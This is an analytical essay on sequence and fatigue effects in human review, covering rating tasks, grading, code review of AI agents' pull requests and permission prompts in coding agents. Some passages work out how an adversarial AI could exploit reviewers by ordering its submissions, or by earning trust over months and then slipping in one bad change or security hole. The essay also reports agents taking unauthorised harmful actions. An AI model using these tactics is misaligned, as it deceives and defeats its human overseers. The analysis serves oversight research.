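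The effect reached back only one or two images, or about ten seconds, and for radiologists it vanished when the two shapes appeared on opposite sides of the screen. English breast screening readers spend about a minute on each woman's images, so much of the effect might fade between cases. The radiologists also never had to decide whether a lesion was present, and Manassi and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested the effect in a real reading room. Longer viewing may even reverse it. Manassi and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had been looking at fatty breast tissue then saw an intermediate image as denser than it was.

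### Runs of good or poor documents

Developers of search engines pay people to rate how relevant documents are to a query. In threshold priming, the first documents in a batch affect the standard that the rater applies to the rest. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (Sakai, Tao and Zeng, 2022) describes a 2013 study of this effect by Scholer and colleagues, which used three search topics and 48 documents per topic. The first 20 documents were of high, medium or low relevance, depending on the group, and the researchers compared the groups' ratings of the other 28. Raters who began with documents of low relevance rated the later ones higher than raters who began with highly relevant documents did.

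This is a contrast effect, but part of it may come from the rating scale. In a 1988 experiment by Eisenberg and Barry, people rated 15 document descriptions on a seven-point scale and avoided very high or low scores at first, apparently saving them for later documents. A reviewer who can only approve or block has no extreme scores to save. Scholer and colleagues used a four-point scale, so their raters could still have done this to some extent.

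In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015) studied how one document affects the rating of the next. For 400 Bing search queries, one group of professional assessors rated a target page as Bad, Good or Perfect with nothing before it. Two other groups rated the same target page immediately after a different page for the same query. After a page they had labelled Good or Perfect, assessors tended to give the target the same label. After a Bad page, they were less likely to call the target Bad than the group that saw no earlier page.

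The same people doing the same task showed assimilation in the first result and contrast in the second. Shokouhi and colleagues suggest that their findings are compatible with Scholer's because 20 documents are enough to change a rater's general expectations but one is not. That could explain the results for Good and Perfect pages, but not why a single Bad page shifted ratings in the opposite direction.

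Order affects overall label quality less than these experiments might suggest. Sakai and colleagues collected 259,000 labels, half from assessors who saw documents in random order and half from assessors who saw the likeliest matches first. Agreement between assessors and time per document differed too little between the two orders to matter in practice. But putting the likeliest matches first led assessors to favour documents that many search engines had ranked highly. The assessors could also go back and correct earlier labels, which someone approving an agent's actions often cannot do.

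Language models that rate documents can show threshold priming too. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a smaller Llama 2 model gave lower scores after a run of relevant documents. The larger Llama 2 model did the opposite in one arrangement, though the effect was barely statistically significant. These models are now old, but the result suggests that replacing a human reviewer with a model does not necessarily remove sequence effects.

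### Carry-over in crowdsourced labels

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, reanalysed labels that online workers had produced for language research. Their method was to predict each label from two things, the correct answer and the worker's previous label:

present label = β₀ + β₁ × (previous label) + β₂ × (correct answer) + noise

If workers judge each item on its own, β₁ is zero. A positive β₁ means assimilation, and a negative one means contrast or the gambler's fallacy. For yes-or-no labels, the researchers used the logistic version of this equation, in which the coefficients apply to the log of the odds.

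β₁ was negative in two yes-or-no tasks. In the first, workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and in the second, which of two events came first. Among workers who were right at least 60% of the time, β₁ was −0.17 in the first task and −0.57 in the second. A worker with a 50% chance of answering "yes" after a "no" would therefore have a 46% chance after a "yes" in the first task and 36% in the second. The effect was weaker or absent when the researchers included all workers, possibly because some gave the same answer to every item without reading.

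When workers scored the quality of translations on a 100-point scale, β₁ was positive, at 0.03 for good workers and 0.19 for those whose work had failed quality checks. Among good workers, it fell over a batch of 100 translations, from 0.044 in the first third to 0.015 in the last. Fatigue would have increased it, and Mathur and colleagues think the workers were getting used to the scale. Carry-over can therefore fall during a session even as fatigue grows.

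Averaging over more workers did not remove the bias, because all the workers on a batch saw it in the same order. With 15 workers per translation, translations that followed a highly rated one still scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than translations that followed a poorly rated one, compared with 0.18 with one worker. Some of this gap is probably real variation in quality, since the comparison did not adjust for how good the translations were, and a β₁ of 0.03 implies a gap of only about 0.07.

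Mathur and colleagues point out that someone could in theory exploit the bias to raise a translation system's score by always placing its output just after a good translation. They propose giving each worker the items in a different random order. Each worker would still be biased, but the biases would differ and largely cancel in the average. They can't cancel this way when one reviewer decides alone.

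### Position in the grading queue

Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, studied grading at a large American public university using records from Canvas, software for handing in and marking student work. The main analysis uses about 10 million of the 30 million records to compare assignments marked by the same grader, adjusting for students' previous grades, their background and how early they handed in the work.

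Scores fell steadily as graders worked through the queue. The 50th to 60th assignments scored 0.2 standard deviations below the first ten, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile. Graders' comments also became more negative and less polite, even for work with the same score.

Canvas lists assignments by surname unless the grader chooses otherwise, which gave the researchers a better test of cause and effect. Students with early initials scored higher under alphabetical grading than when graders followed no clear order, and students with late initials scored lower. Some graders worked from Z to A, and under them students with late initials had the advantage. Differences between students with different surnames cannot explain that reversal. The gap was only a few hundredths of a standard deviation, partly because most queues are short. Even among students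 with initials from U to Z, only 3% of assignments were in places 51 to 60.

The evidence that later grading is less accurate is weaker. Students whose work came late in the queue asked for regrades more often, but Pei and colleagues defined an assignment's place in the queue by the last time anyone changed its grade. If a grader revised a mark after a complaint, the assignment would move to the end of the recorded queue. Complaints would then appear to cluster among late assignments even if the grader had been equally careful throughout. The surname comparison is less open to this problem, and it showed far smaller differences in regrade requests.

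The graders became harsher as they went on, while breast-screening readers recalled fewer women for further tests and busy baggage screeners searched fewer bags. A reviewer who behaves like a tired screener would be more likely to pass a bad item at the end of a long queue, while one who behaves like a tired grader would be less likely to pass it.

### Labelling over hours and weeks

Recent studies of people who label data for AI research have found mixed results over longer periods. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports the steepest decline. Three students labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, in seven batches. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average run of identical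 labels also grew, from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, which the researchers interpret as labelling on autopilot.

Both findings have other possible explanations. Given how common each label was in the finished data set, tweets in random order would produce runs averaging 1.6, so the late runs are only slightly longer than chance. Agreement depended mainly on timing. It was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within the same minute and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues link the wider spacing of later batches to university tests and deadlines. The students also agreed almost perfectly on a quarter of the tweets, always labelling them within a minute of each other. They might have been sitting together and discussing these tweets, although they had been told to work independently. If so, the high early agreement would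 be the misleading figure.

Hidden repeats give a cleaner test, because the item stays the same and only its position changes. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled phrases from research papers as annoying or not, in random order, with 80 items appearing twice. One person gave the same label both times to 61 of the repeated items, and the other to 67. Changes into and out of "annoying" were few and roughly balanced. One person's rate of "annoying" labels rose between two batches labelled on different days, but it was flat within each batch. The sample was too small to reveal a small drift, but it shows that much of a reviewer's inconsistency can have no direction.

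A high average can also hide one person's sharp decline. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined people who each labelled 200 small images and were right 94.9% of the time overall. One of them was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. The researchers picked this person out because of the pattern, so the case does not show how common such lapses are, but it does show that they can start abruptly and too late for a check of the first hundred items to catch.

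Effort can fall without any clear loss of accuracy. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that online workers fact-checking political and other statements spent less time and ran fewer web searches on later statements. Either learning the task or boredom could explain this.

Sequence effects also occur in subjective labelling. Beck, Eckman and colleagues found in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that people's judgments changed with the order of the items. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next seemed more objective than it would have otherwise. This is one person's impression, but it matches the contrast that Scholer and colleagues measured after a run of documents.

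### Satisficing and agreement

Survey researchers have studied another way judgment can weaken over a long series of questions. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, or settling for an answer that is good enough, to questionnaires. To answer a question well, people must understand it, search their memory, combine what comes to mind into a judgment, and turn that judgment into one of the available answers. In weak satisficing they go through all four steps carelessly, and in strong satisficing they skip the search and the judgment and pick any answer that looks defensible. Krosnick argued that satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder and as people have less ability or motivation.

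One result is acquiescence, or agreeing by default. A person who considers a statement briefly tends to think of reasons it might be true and stops before thinking of reasons against it. Another result is straight-lining, in which people give the same answer to every item in a list.

The evidence that identical answers become more common as a questionnaire goes on is stronger than the evidence that agreement does. In 1981 Herzog and Bachman found that American high-school students were more likely to give the same answer to a whole set of items when the set came late in a long questionnaire. Galesic and Bosnjak found in 2009 that answers late in a web survey were faster, shorter and more uniform. Identical answers are not always agreement, since someone can choose the midpoint of a scale every time. But Krosnick and Stanley Presser, in a 2010 handbook chapter on questionnaire design, list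 fatigue from many earlier questions among the conditions that increase acquiescence.

The same chapter reports that, across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, while only 42% disagreed with its opposite. In studies that compared question formats, the share of people endorsing a view was 14 percentage points higher when they were asked to agree or disagree than when they had to choose between two opposing statements.

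The traditional correction for agreement by default is balanced wording. Half the statements favour one view and half favour the other, so a person who agrees with everything ends up in the middle of the scale. This corrects the average but doesn't make any single answer more accurate. The equivalent for a reviewer would be to alternate "Approve this?" with "Block this?". That might balance the totals, but a reviewer inclined to say yes would still tend to approve a bad item when asked "Approve this?". Forced choice works better because neither option is simply "yes", though it doesn't prevent satisficing, since a hurried person can still choose the first option that seems plausible.

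These results apply only partly to approve-or-reject work. Most of the survey questions ask for opinions, which have no correct answer, and the respondent loses nothing by agreeing. A reviewer has evidence to examine and may be held responsible for a mistake. Most items a reviewer sees are also harmless, so approval is usually correct, and frequent approval is not in itself a sign of acquiescence.

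Effort is the more useful part of the comparison. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked tables of emissions data that an AI system had filled in. Some only had to mark errors, while others also had to supply the correct value. Those who had to supply corrections missed more errors, but they also made fewer needless changes. This tendency to save work was weak, but it fits Krosnick's account, because requiring a correction made saying "no" more work without changing the evidence. Approval systems that ask for a reason only when the reviewer blocks something also make rejecting more work than approving.

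The study found no carry-over from the accuracy of the AI system's first three tables to how people treated the next seven. Ten tables are too few to rule out a habit that forms over hundreds of approvals, but the result is evidence against the idea that a few good items at the start are enough to make a reviewer less careful. People's general attitudes to AI mattered more. Those who viewed it less favourably made more corrections and were more accurate overall.

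### Toward the last item or away from it

The experiments on carry-over do not agree on its direction:

| Task | What came before | Next judgment moved |
|---|---|---|
| Matching shapes on mammograms | One shape, seconds earlier | Toward it |
| Scoring translations out of 100 | One translation | Toward it |
| Labelling web pages | One page labelled Good or Perfect | Toward it |
| Labelling web pages | One page labelled Bad | Away from it |
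| Rating documents on four levels | Twenty documents | Away from them |
| Yes-or-no questions about language | One answer | Away from it |
| Asylum, loan and umpiring decisions | One decision | Away from it |

Assimilation seems more likely when the previous item is recent and similar, and when the scale is fine enough for a rating to drift a little. Contrast seems more likely after a long run that has set a standard, after a clearly different item, or when people expect a certain mix of answers. Yes-or-no decisions mostly show contrast here, so contrast is the better guess for approve-or-reject work. But answers in those tasks were far more evenly split than in a stream where nearly everything is harmless, and the direction can change within one task, as with the Bad web pages.

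This uncertainty matters to anyone who wants to use carry-over deliberately. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2 and a threshold midway between the curves, and that each item's apparent harmfulness shifts by 13% of its distance from the previous item, as the radiologists' shapes did. Without carry-over, the reviewer has an 84% chance of catching a typical bad item. If the item follows a typical harmless one, the chance falls to 77% when the shift is toward the previous item and rises to 90% when it is away. Submitting something harmless first would therefore help an adversarial model with some reviewers and hurt it with others. It would also usually make little difference, because when bad items are rare, almost all of them already follow a harmless one. To exploit a shift away from the previous item, the model would have to submit something conspicuously bad first, which could prompt the reviewer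 to look more closely at everything that follows.

If a model chooses an order that changes the approval rate by b percentage points and has a probability p of having guessed the direction correctly, its expected gain is

(2p − 1) × b

With a 4-point effect, like the one in the sentence task, and a 70% chance of being right, the gain is 1.6 points. The model could improve its guess by watching the reviewer. It would need roughly 1,000 decisions on borderline items, about 500 after each kind of predecessor, to have a 90% chance of identifying the direction of that effect. Few reviewers make that many borderline decisions in a week. A model that could pool records from thousands of reviewers would collect enough decisions quickly, but it would learn the average direction, which may be wrong for the person reviewing its next request.

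## Code review: position in the list and growing approval of AI agents' code

Programmers who share a codebase usually propose changes in a pull request, a bundle of edits that often covers several files. On GitHub, a widely used code-hosting site, a reviewer sees the added and deleted lines in each file and can comment on particular lines. The reviewer then approves the pull request, requests changes, or comments without deciding. A pull request may go through several rounds of review before someone merges it into the codebase or closes it.

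Order can affect code review in two ways. Reviewers may treat a file differently depending on where it appears in the pull request, and they may treat a pull request differently depending on how many they have already reviewed from the same author, who may now be an AI agent.

### The same bug in the first file or the last

GitHub lists files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects, of which 26,685 had at least one review comment. Files further down the list received fewer comments (a rank correlation of −0.20). The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test file, since test files draw fewer comments and tend to come last alphabetically.

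Fewer comments do not necessarily mean more missed bugs, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked 106 developers to review a code change spanning five short files, without telling them that two files contained bugs. The researchers put one bug in the first file and the other in the last, choosing at random which went where. In one bug, the documentation specified a 10% discount for customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. In the other, a missing "break" statement caused the code to add a second charge, intended for other countries, to parcels going to the United Kingdom.

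| Bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the discount bug is statistically reliable, while the smaller one for the missing "break" could be due to chance. The share of developers who found the discount bug fell by about 41%. Fregnan and colleagues describe this result as 64% lower odds of detection, which is easy to misread as a 64% drop in that share.

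They suggest that position mattered more for the discount bug because finding it meant comparing the code with its documentation, whereas a missing "break" is a familiar pattern that reviewers can spot without understanding the rest of the code. That is plausible, but the experiment was too small to show that position affected the two bugs differently. Since every developer had one bug in each position, the results can be combined. Thirty-four developers found only the bug in the first file and 16 found only the one in the last, a gap that would rarely arise by chance.

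Developers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. The whole change was about 300 lines at most, so hours of accumulated fatigue cannot explain the difference. It looks more like baggage screeners quitting their searches early. Nearly three-quarters of the developers said afterwards that a file's position had not affected whether they found the bugs.

Records from real projects suggest a much smaller effect. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 pull requests and checked whether the next pull request to change each file fixed a bug in it. It did for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in 30th. Part of this small gap may be unrelated to attention, because only very large pull requests have a 30th file.

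The measure is also so noisy that it could hide a moderate effect of position. It counts more than half of all files as containing a bug that reviewers missed, and the later fix may be for an older bug or one that no reviewer could have seen. The experiment is therefore better evidence that position can matter, although it tested only two bugs.

Rahman and colleagues also found slightly more comments on files that later needed a fix than on other files. Reviewers may comment most on complicated code, where they are also more likely to miss bugs. The number of comments is therefore a poor measure of how many defects a reviewer has caught.

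### Four hundred reviewers of agents' code

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked whether people become more lenient as they review more code from AI agents. They used AIDev, a public dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) built from pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Yu and colleagues used the part of the dataset from late December 2024 to July 2025 that covers projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. They analyzed 11,429 reviews by the 400 people who had each reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times.

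The table compares reviewers' first tenth of reviews with their last. The comment-only row is what remains after the other two outcomes.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented only | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The most frequent reviewers count most in these figures, but the trend does not depend on a few of them. From the first half of their reviews to the second, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%.

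These approval rates are shares of reviews, not of pull requests. If a reviewer comments twice on a pull request and then approves it, the approval rate is one in three. If the next pull request needs only one round of comments before approval, the rate is one in two, although the reviewer has approved both. This matters because agents' pull requests often go through several reviews. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found an average of 3.6 human reviews per Copilot pull request in the same dataset.

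The approval rate could therefore have risen without reviewers accepting anything they would once have refused. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. The share of Copilot's pull requests that people merged stayed roughly flat over the dataset's 11 weeks of Copilot data, yet Copilot's reviewers showed the clearest rise in approval. The comparison is inexact, because newcomers could have kept the overall merge rate steady while individual reviewers grew more lenient.

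The 22% fall in inline comments may largely follow from the rise in approvals, so it may not be separate evidence of declining effort. If approvals carried no inline comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4, the change in the approval rate alone would lower the average from 1.01 to 0.81, close to the observed 0.79. Some approvals do carry comments, so this is the most that the change could explain. The rise in approvals would also explain why Yu and colleagues found that comments fell among reviewers who became more approving but not among those whose approval rate stayed about the same.

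According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 28% of human review comments on agents' pull requests in this dataset gave the agent instructions rather than judging the code. A reviewer who needs to give fewer instructions will comment less, even if they inspect the code just as carefully.

Waiting times rose along with approval. The median time from the opening of a pull request to the review was 3.9 hours in the first half of people's reviews and 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues think that pull requests waited longer in a queue and then got less active attention. The longer queue is plausible, but nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading. The waiting time is also measured from when the pull request opens, so a review in a later round counts as slow even if the reviewer responds promptly to the latest version.

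### Experience, calendar time and human-written code

If approval rose because agents improved during 2025, when several of them received updates, it should follow the date more closely than each reviewer's experience. Yu and colleagues fitted a separate model for each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from both the number of reviews the person had done and the date. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with the date for 46%, which is about what chance would give.

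This favours experience, but less strongly than the figures suggest. Each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and half of the 400 reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer. With so few decisions, the effects of experience and date are hard to separate.

The researchers also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code less often than human code (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, approval of human code had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 percentage points below the rate for agents' code, which reached 41.7% in July. Reviewers were therefore not becoming more lenient in general.

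However, the agents included in the monthly figures changed over time. Pinna and colleagues' dates show that Devin was the only one of the five in January, and that Codex and Copilot were added in mid-May. The comparison also covers reviewers as a group. Only 26 people had reviewed enough agents' code in both the early and late months for Yu and colleagues to follow them individually.

Comparing each agent only with itself avoids the first problem. Approval of Copilot's code rose by 9.1 percentage points between the first and second halves of people's reviews (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3). Approval rose by 3.8 points for Devin and 1.8 for Codex, and fell by 1.4 for Cursor, but these three changes could be due to chance. Among people who had reviewed code from more than one agent, approval rose by about nine points each for Copilot, Devin and Codex. This suggests that the reviewers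 changed, rather than one agent's code, but it is based on only 75 reviewer-agent pairs.

Pull requests did not get smaller over the period, so shorter changes do not explain the rise in approval. But size is only a rough measure of difficulty, since a 60-line correction to a help page is easier to check than a 60-line change to a login system.

People learning to use the agents could also explain most of these results. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes how a project's maintainer assigns a task to Copilot, which writes the code and opens the pull request, so the reviewer may be the person who asked for the code. With practice, that person may choose more suitable tasks and describe them more clearly, and so get better code from the same agent. Approval would then rise with experience rather than with the date, and for several agents at once but not for colleagues' code,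 just as it would under habituation.

### Earned trust or habituation

The study's main gap, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody measured whether the code these reviewers saw was getting better. They still favour habituation because comments became fewer and shorter, whereas they expect a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent to approve more but inspect just as closely. But people normally check less when they have good reason to trust, and few read a reliable colleague's work as closely as a stranger's.

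A worked example shows how different the two explanations are and why approval rates cannot distinguish them. Suppose that a fifth of an agent's changes are bad, and that a reviewer with a d′ of 2 uses the criterion that maximizes correct decisions. In the second row, the agent improves until only a tenth of its changes are bad, and the reviewer adjusts the criterion to again maximize correct decisions. In the third row, the agent stays the same, but the reviewer starts approving 61% of changes without reading them.

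| | Bad changes submitted, per 100 | Approval rate | Miss rate | Bad changes approved, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 84% | 38% | 7.6 |
| Agent improves, reviewer adjusts | 10 | 94% | 54% | 5.4 |
| Agent unchanged, reviewer stops reading most changes | 20 | 94% | 76% | 15.2 |

The approval rate rises to 94% in both cases, but fewer bad changes get through than before in one case and twice as many in the other. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would need to know which changes were bad, for example by planting similar bugs early and late in each reviewer's experience.

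Reviewers miss a larger share of bad changes when bad changes are rare (the prevalence effect), even if their trust in the agent is justified. This is harmless on average if the agent really has improved, but an adversarial model could exploit it by submitting good work for months and then one bad change. Such a model would benefit from both the reviewer's habituation and the trust it had earned.

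In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 62.5% of respondents said they checked AI-written code more deeply because it can look clean and still be wrong. But in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), more than half of developers agreed that AI-written code had affected their fatigue and patience for review. Both may be true of the same person. These self-reports are not strong evidence about the accuracy of reviews, since many developers in the file-order experiment saw no effect of position on their own work.

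### Twice the output and no more reverts

If reviewers were letting many more defects through, the damage should eventually appear in the software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines whether that damage appeared at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

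The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. Total volume had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load had doubled. Review changed in several ways over the study:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
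| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. This looks more like a fixed amount of careful review spread over more code than like people losing the ability to review. The study does not test habituation directly, because it did not track how each reviewer's decisions changed with experience.

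Even so, reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end than at the start. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because it caused trouble. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature, after adjusting for how busy they were.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is how He and colleagues interpret it, but weaker evidence that human reviewers remained as accurate as before. The automated reviewers may have caught what people missed, or the AI-written code may have contained fewer serious defects. Human review at this company may also never have stopped many of the defects that lead to reverts, in which case doing less of it would not produce more reverts.

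Reverts also capture only a fraction of missed defects. For a defect to lead to a revert, someone has to notice the problem, trace it to a particular change and decide that undoing the change is better than repairing it. Kraishan points out that searching for reverts by their descriptions, as he did, misses cases where a programmer quietly rewrites the faulty code. Suppose that developers revert 2% of changes for reasons unrelated to review, that another 5% contain a missed defect, and that one in ten of those defects leads to a revert. The revert rate is then 2.5%, and doubling the number of missed defects would raise it only to 3%.

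Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects for up to a year after merging. Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of the lines that agents wrote and 2.7% of those that people wrote. After adjustment for project and file type, the rate of bug fixes was 51% higher for agents' lines (95% confidence interval 6% to 116%). The estimated rate of reverts was 42% higher, but the interval ran from 43% lower to 254% higher, so a study that counted only reverts would have found no reliable difference between agents' code and human code.

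Xia and Miller also found that agents' code needed more upkeep, relative to human code, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share merged without review was associated with about 6% more upkeep. Review may have prevented some upkeep, but projects that skip review may also be less careful in other ways.

All of these measures depend on someone discovering the defect. That is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, which often cause visible failures. But a security hole that an adversarial model inserted deliberately might cause no failure until someone exploited it, so the revert rate would stay flat in the meantime.

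## Permission prompts in coding agents: 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

While working, a coding agent may show a permission prompt and wait for the user to approve or refuse a command or file change. Prompts cover risks that reviewing a pull request afterward cannot, because a command can delete a database or send a password to a stranger without leaving a trace in the finished code.

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file write and every shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. An agent fixing one bug might edit three files, run the tests, install a missing package and run the tests again, which comes to six prompts. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who complained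 that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

The prompts often give the user little information. Most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

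Many users therefore arrange to see fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that always allows some kind of shell command, and most of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and uninformative prompts played a part in 31.

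### What approval rates show

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's first report on the subject in 2026, said that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, and Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex.

The contrast also has a more innocent explanation. People who reject a plan often just want a different approach, and once they have agreed to a plan, most of the commands that follow carry it out. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 65% said they stepped in when an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, but only 34% said they did so when it was about to run a risky command. The rise from 93% to 97% may also have causes other than growing carelessness,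 since Anthropic released new models during the year and users kept adding rules that changed which commands triggered a prompt.

Developers' accounts are better evidence of reflexive approval. Of the 107 who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about prompts, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions until the requests began to look alike, and said, "So after that, I stopped caring." Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns from past approvals what to allow, because a long record of clicking "allow" may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference.

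Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this (70%) than those who had not (43%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

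### One dangerous prompt per session

To find out how often people approve dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment set up for the study. The testers were told only that it was a coding study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

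The testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature in which a language model approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. This classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. It blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. The published totals imply the following breakdown:

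| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands the classifier missed were also harder than average for people to catch. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, the share blocked would have risen from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

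Anthropic did not report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in this experiment, and a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%. In an earlier test, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%, which includes the 11% it missed in the later experiment.

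The closest available estimate of how often the testers refused harmless commands is the 3% of prompts that ordinary users reject. If the testers refused them at that rate, their d′ was about 0.8, far below the reviewer's d′ of 2 in the worked examples. A higher criterion mostly lets borderline items through, so it is unlikely to explain why the testers missed 86% of commands that were clearly dangerous. More likely, many testers did not read the command, did not understand it or did not mind what it did.

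### The fall from 17% to 5%

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue or habituation, and it is the largest proportional fall in detection in any of the workplace-style studies so far. If the early rate had held throughout, testers would have caught about 179 commands, only 36 more than they did, so the decline during sessions accounts for about 4% of the 910 misses. Some testers may already have had the habit of clicking through prompts when they started. If so, habituation explains more of the misses, but starting a new session did not undo the habit.

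The cause of the decline is uncertain, partly because Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt's position was random. Even if it was, only testers whose sessions produced more than 50 prompts could receive the command that late, and people who approve quickly probably get through more prompts. Suppose that half the testers block dangerous commands at a constant rate of 29%, the hasty other half at a constant 5%, and only the hasty ones get past 50 prompts. The block rate would then be 17% early and 5% late without anyone's behaviour changing. A fair test would randomise the position and compare early and late placements only among testers with long sessions.

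Harder commands late in the session are a less likely explanation. The classifier's block rate stayed flat as sessions went on. People and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, so its block rate would probably have fallen too if the later commands had been harder to recognise.

Anthropic also did not report how many sessions passed 50 prompts. If the block rate in the middle of sessions lay between the early and late rates, the overall rate of 13.6% implies that the command can have appeared after 50 prompts in at most about 28% of sessions, or 300. With 300 such sessions, a 5% block rate would mean 15 blocked commands and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%. With 40 sessions, it would mean two blocked commands and an interval from under 1% to 17%, which is wide enough to include no decline.

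### A mock environment and an interested company

The testers had little reason to protect files that were not theirs. Salerno and colleagues found that 82% of developers were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Developers would therefore probably block more than 13.6% of such commands in their own projects. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

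Evidence from real projects supports the experiment's result, but it is weaker. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

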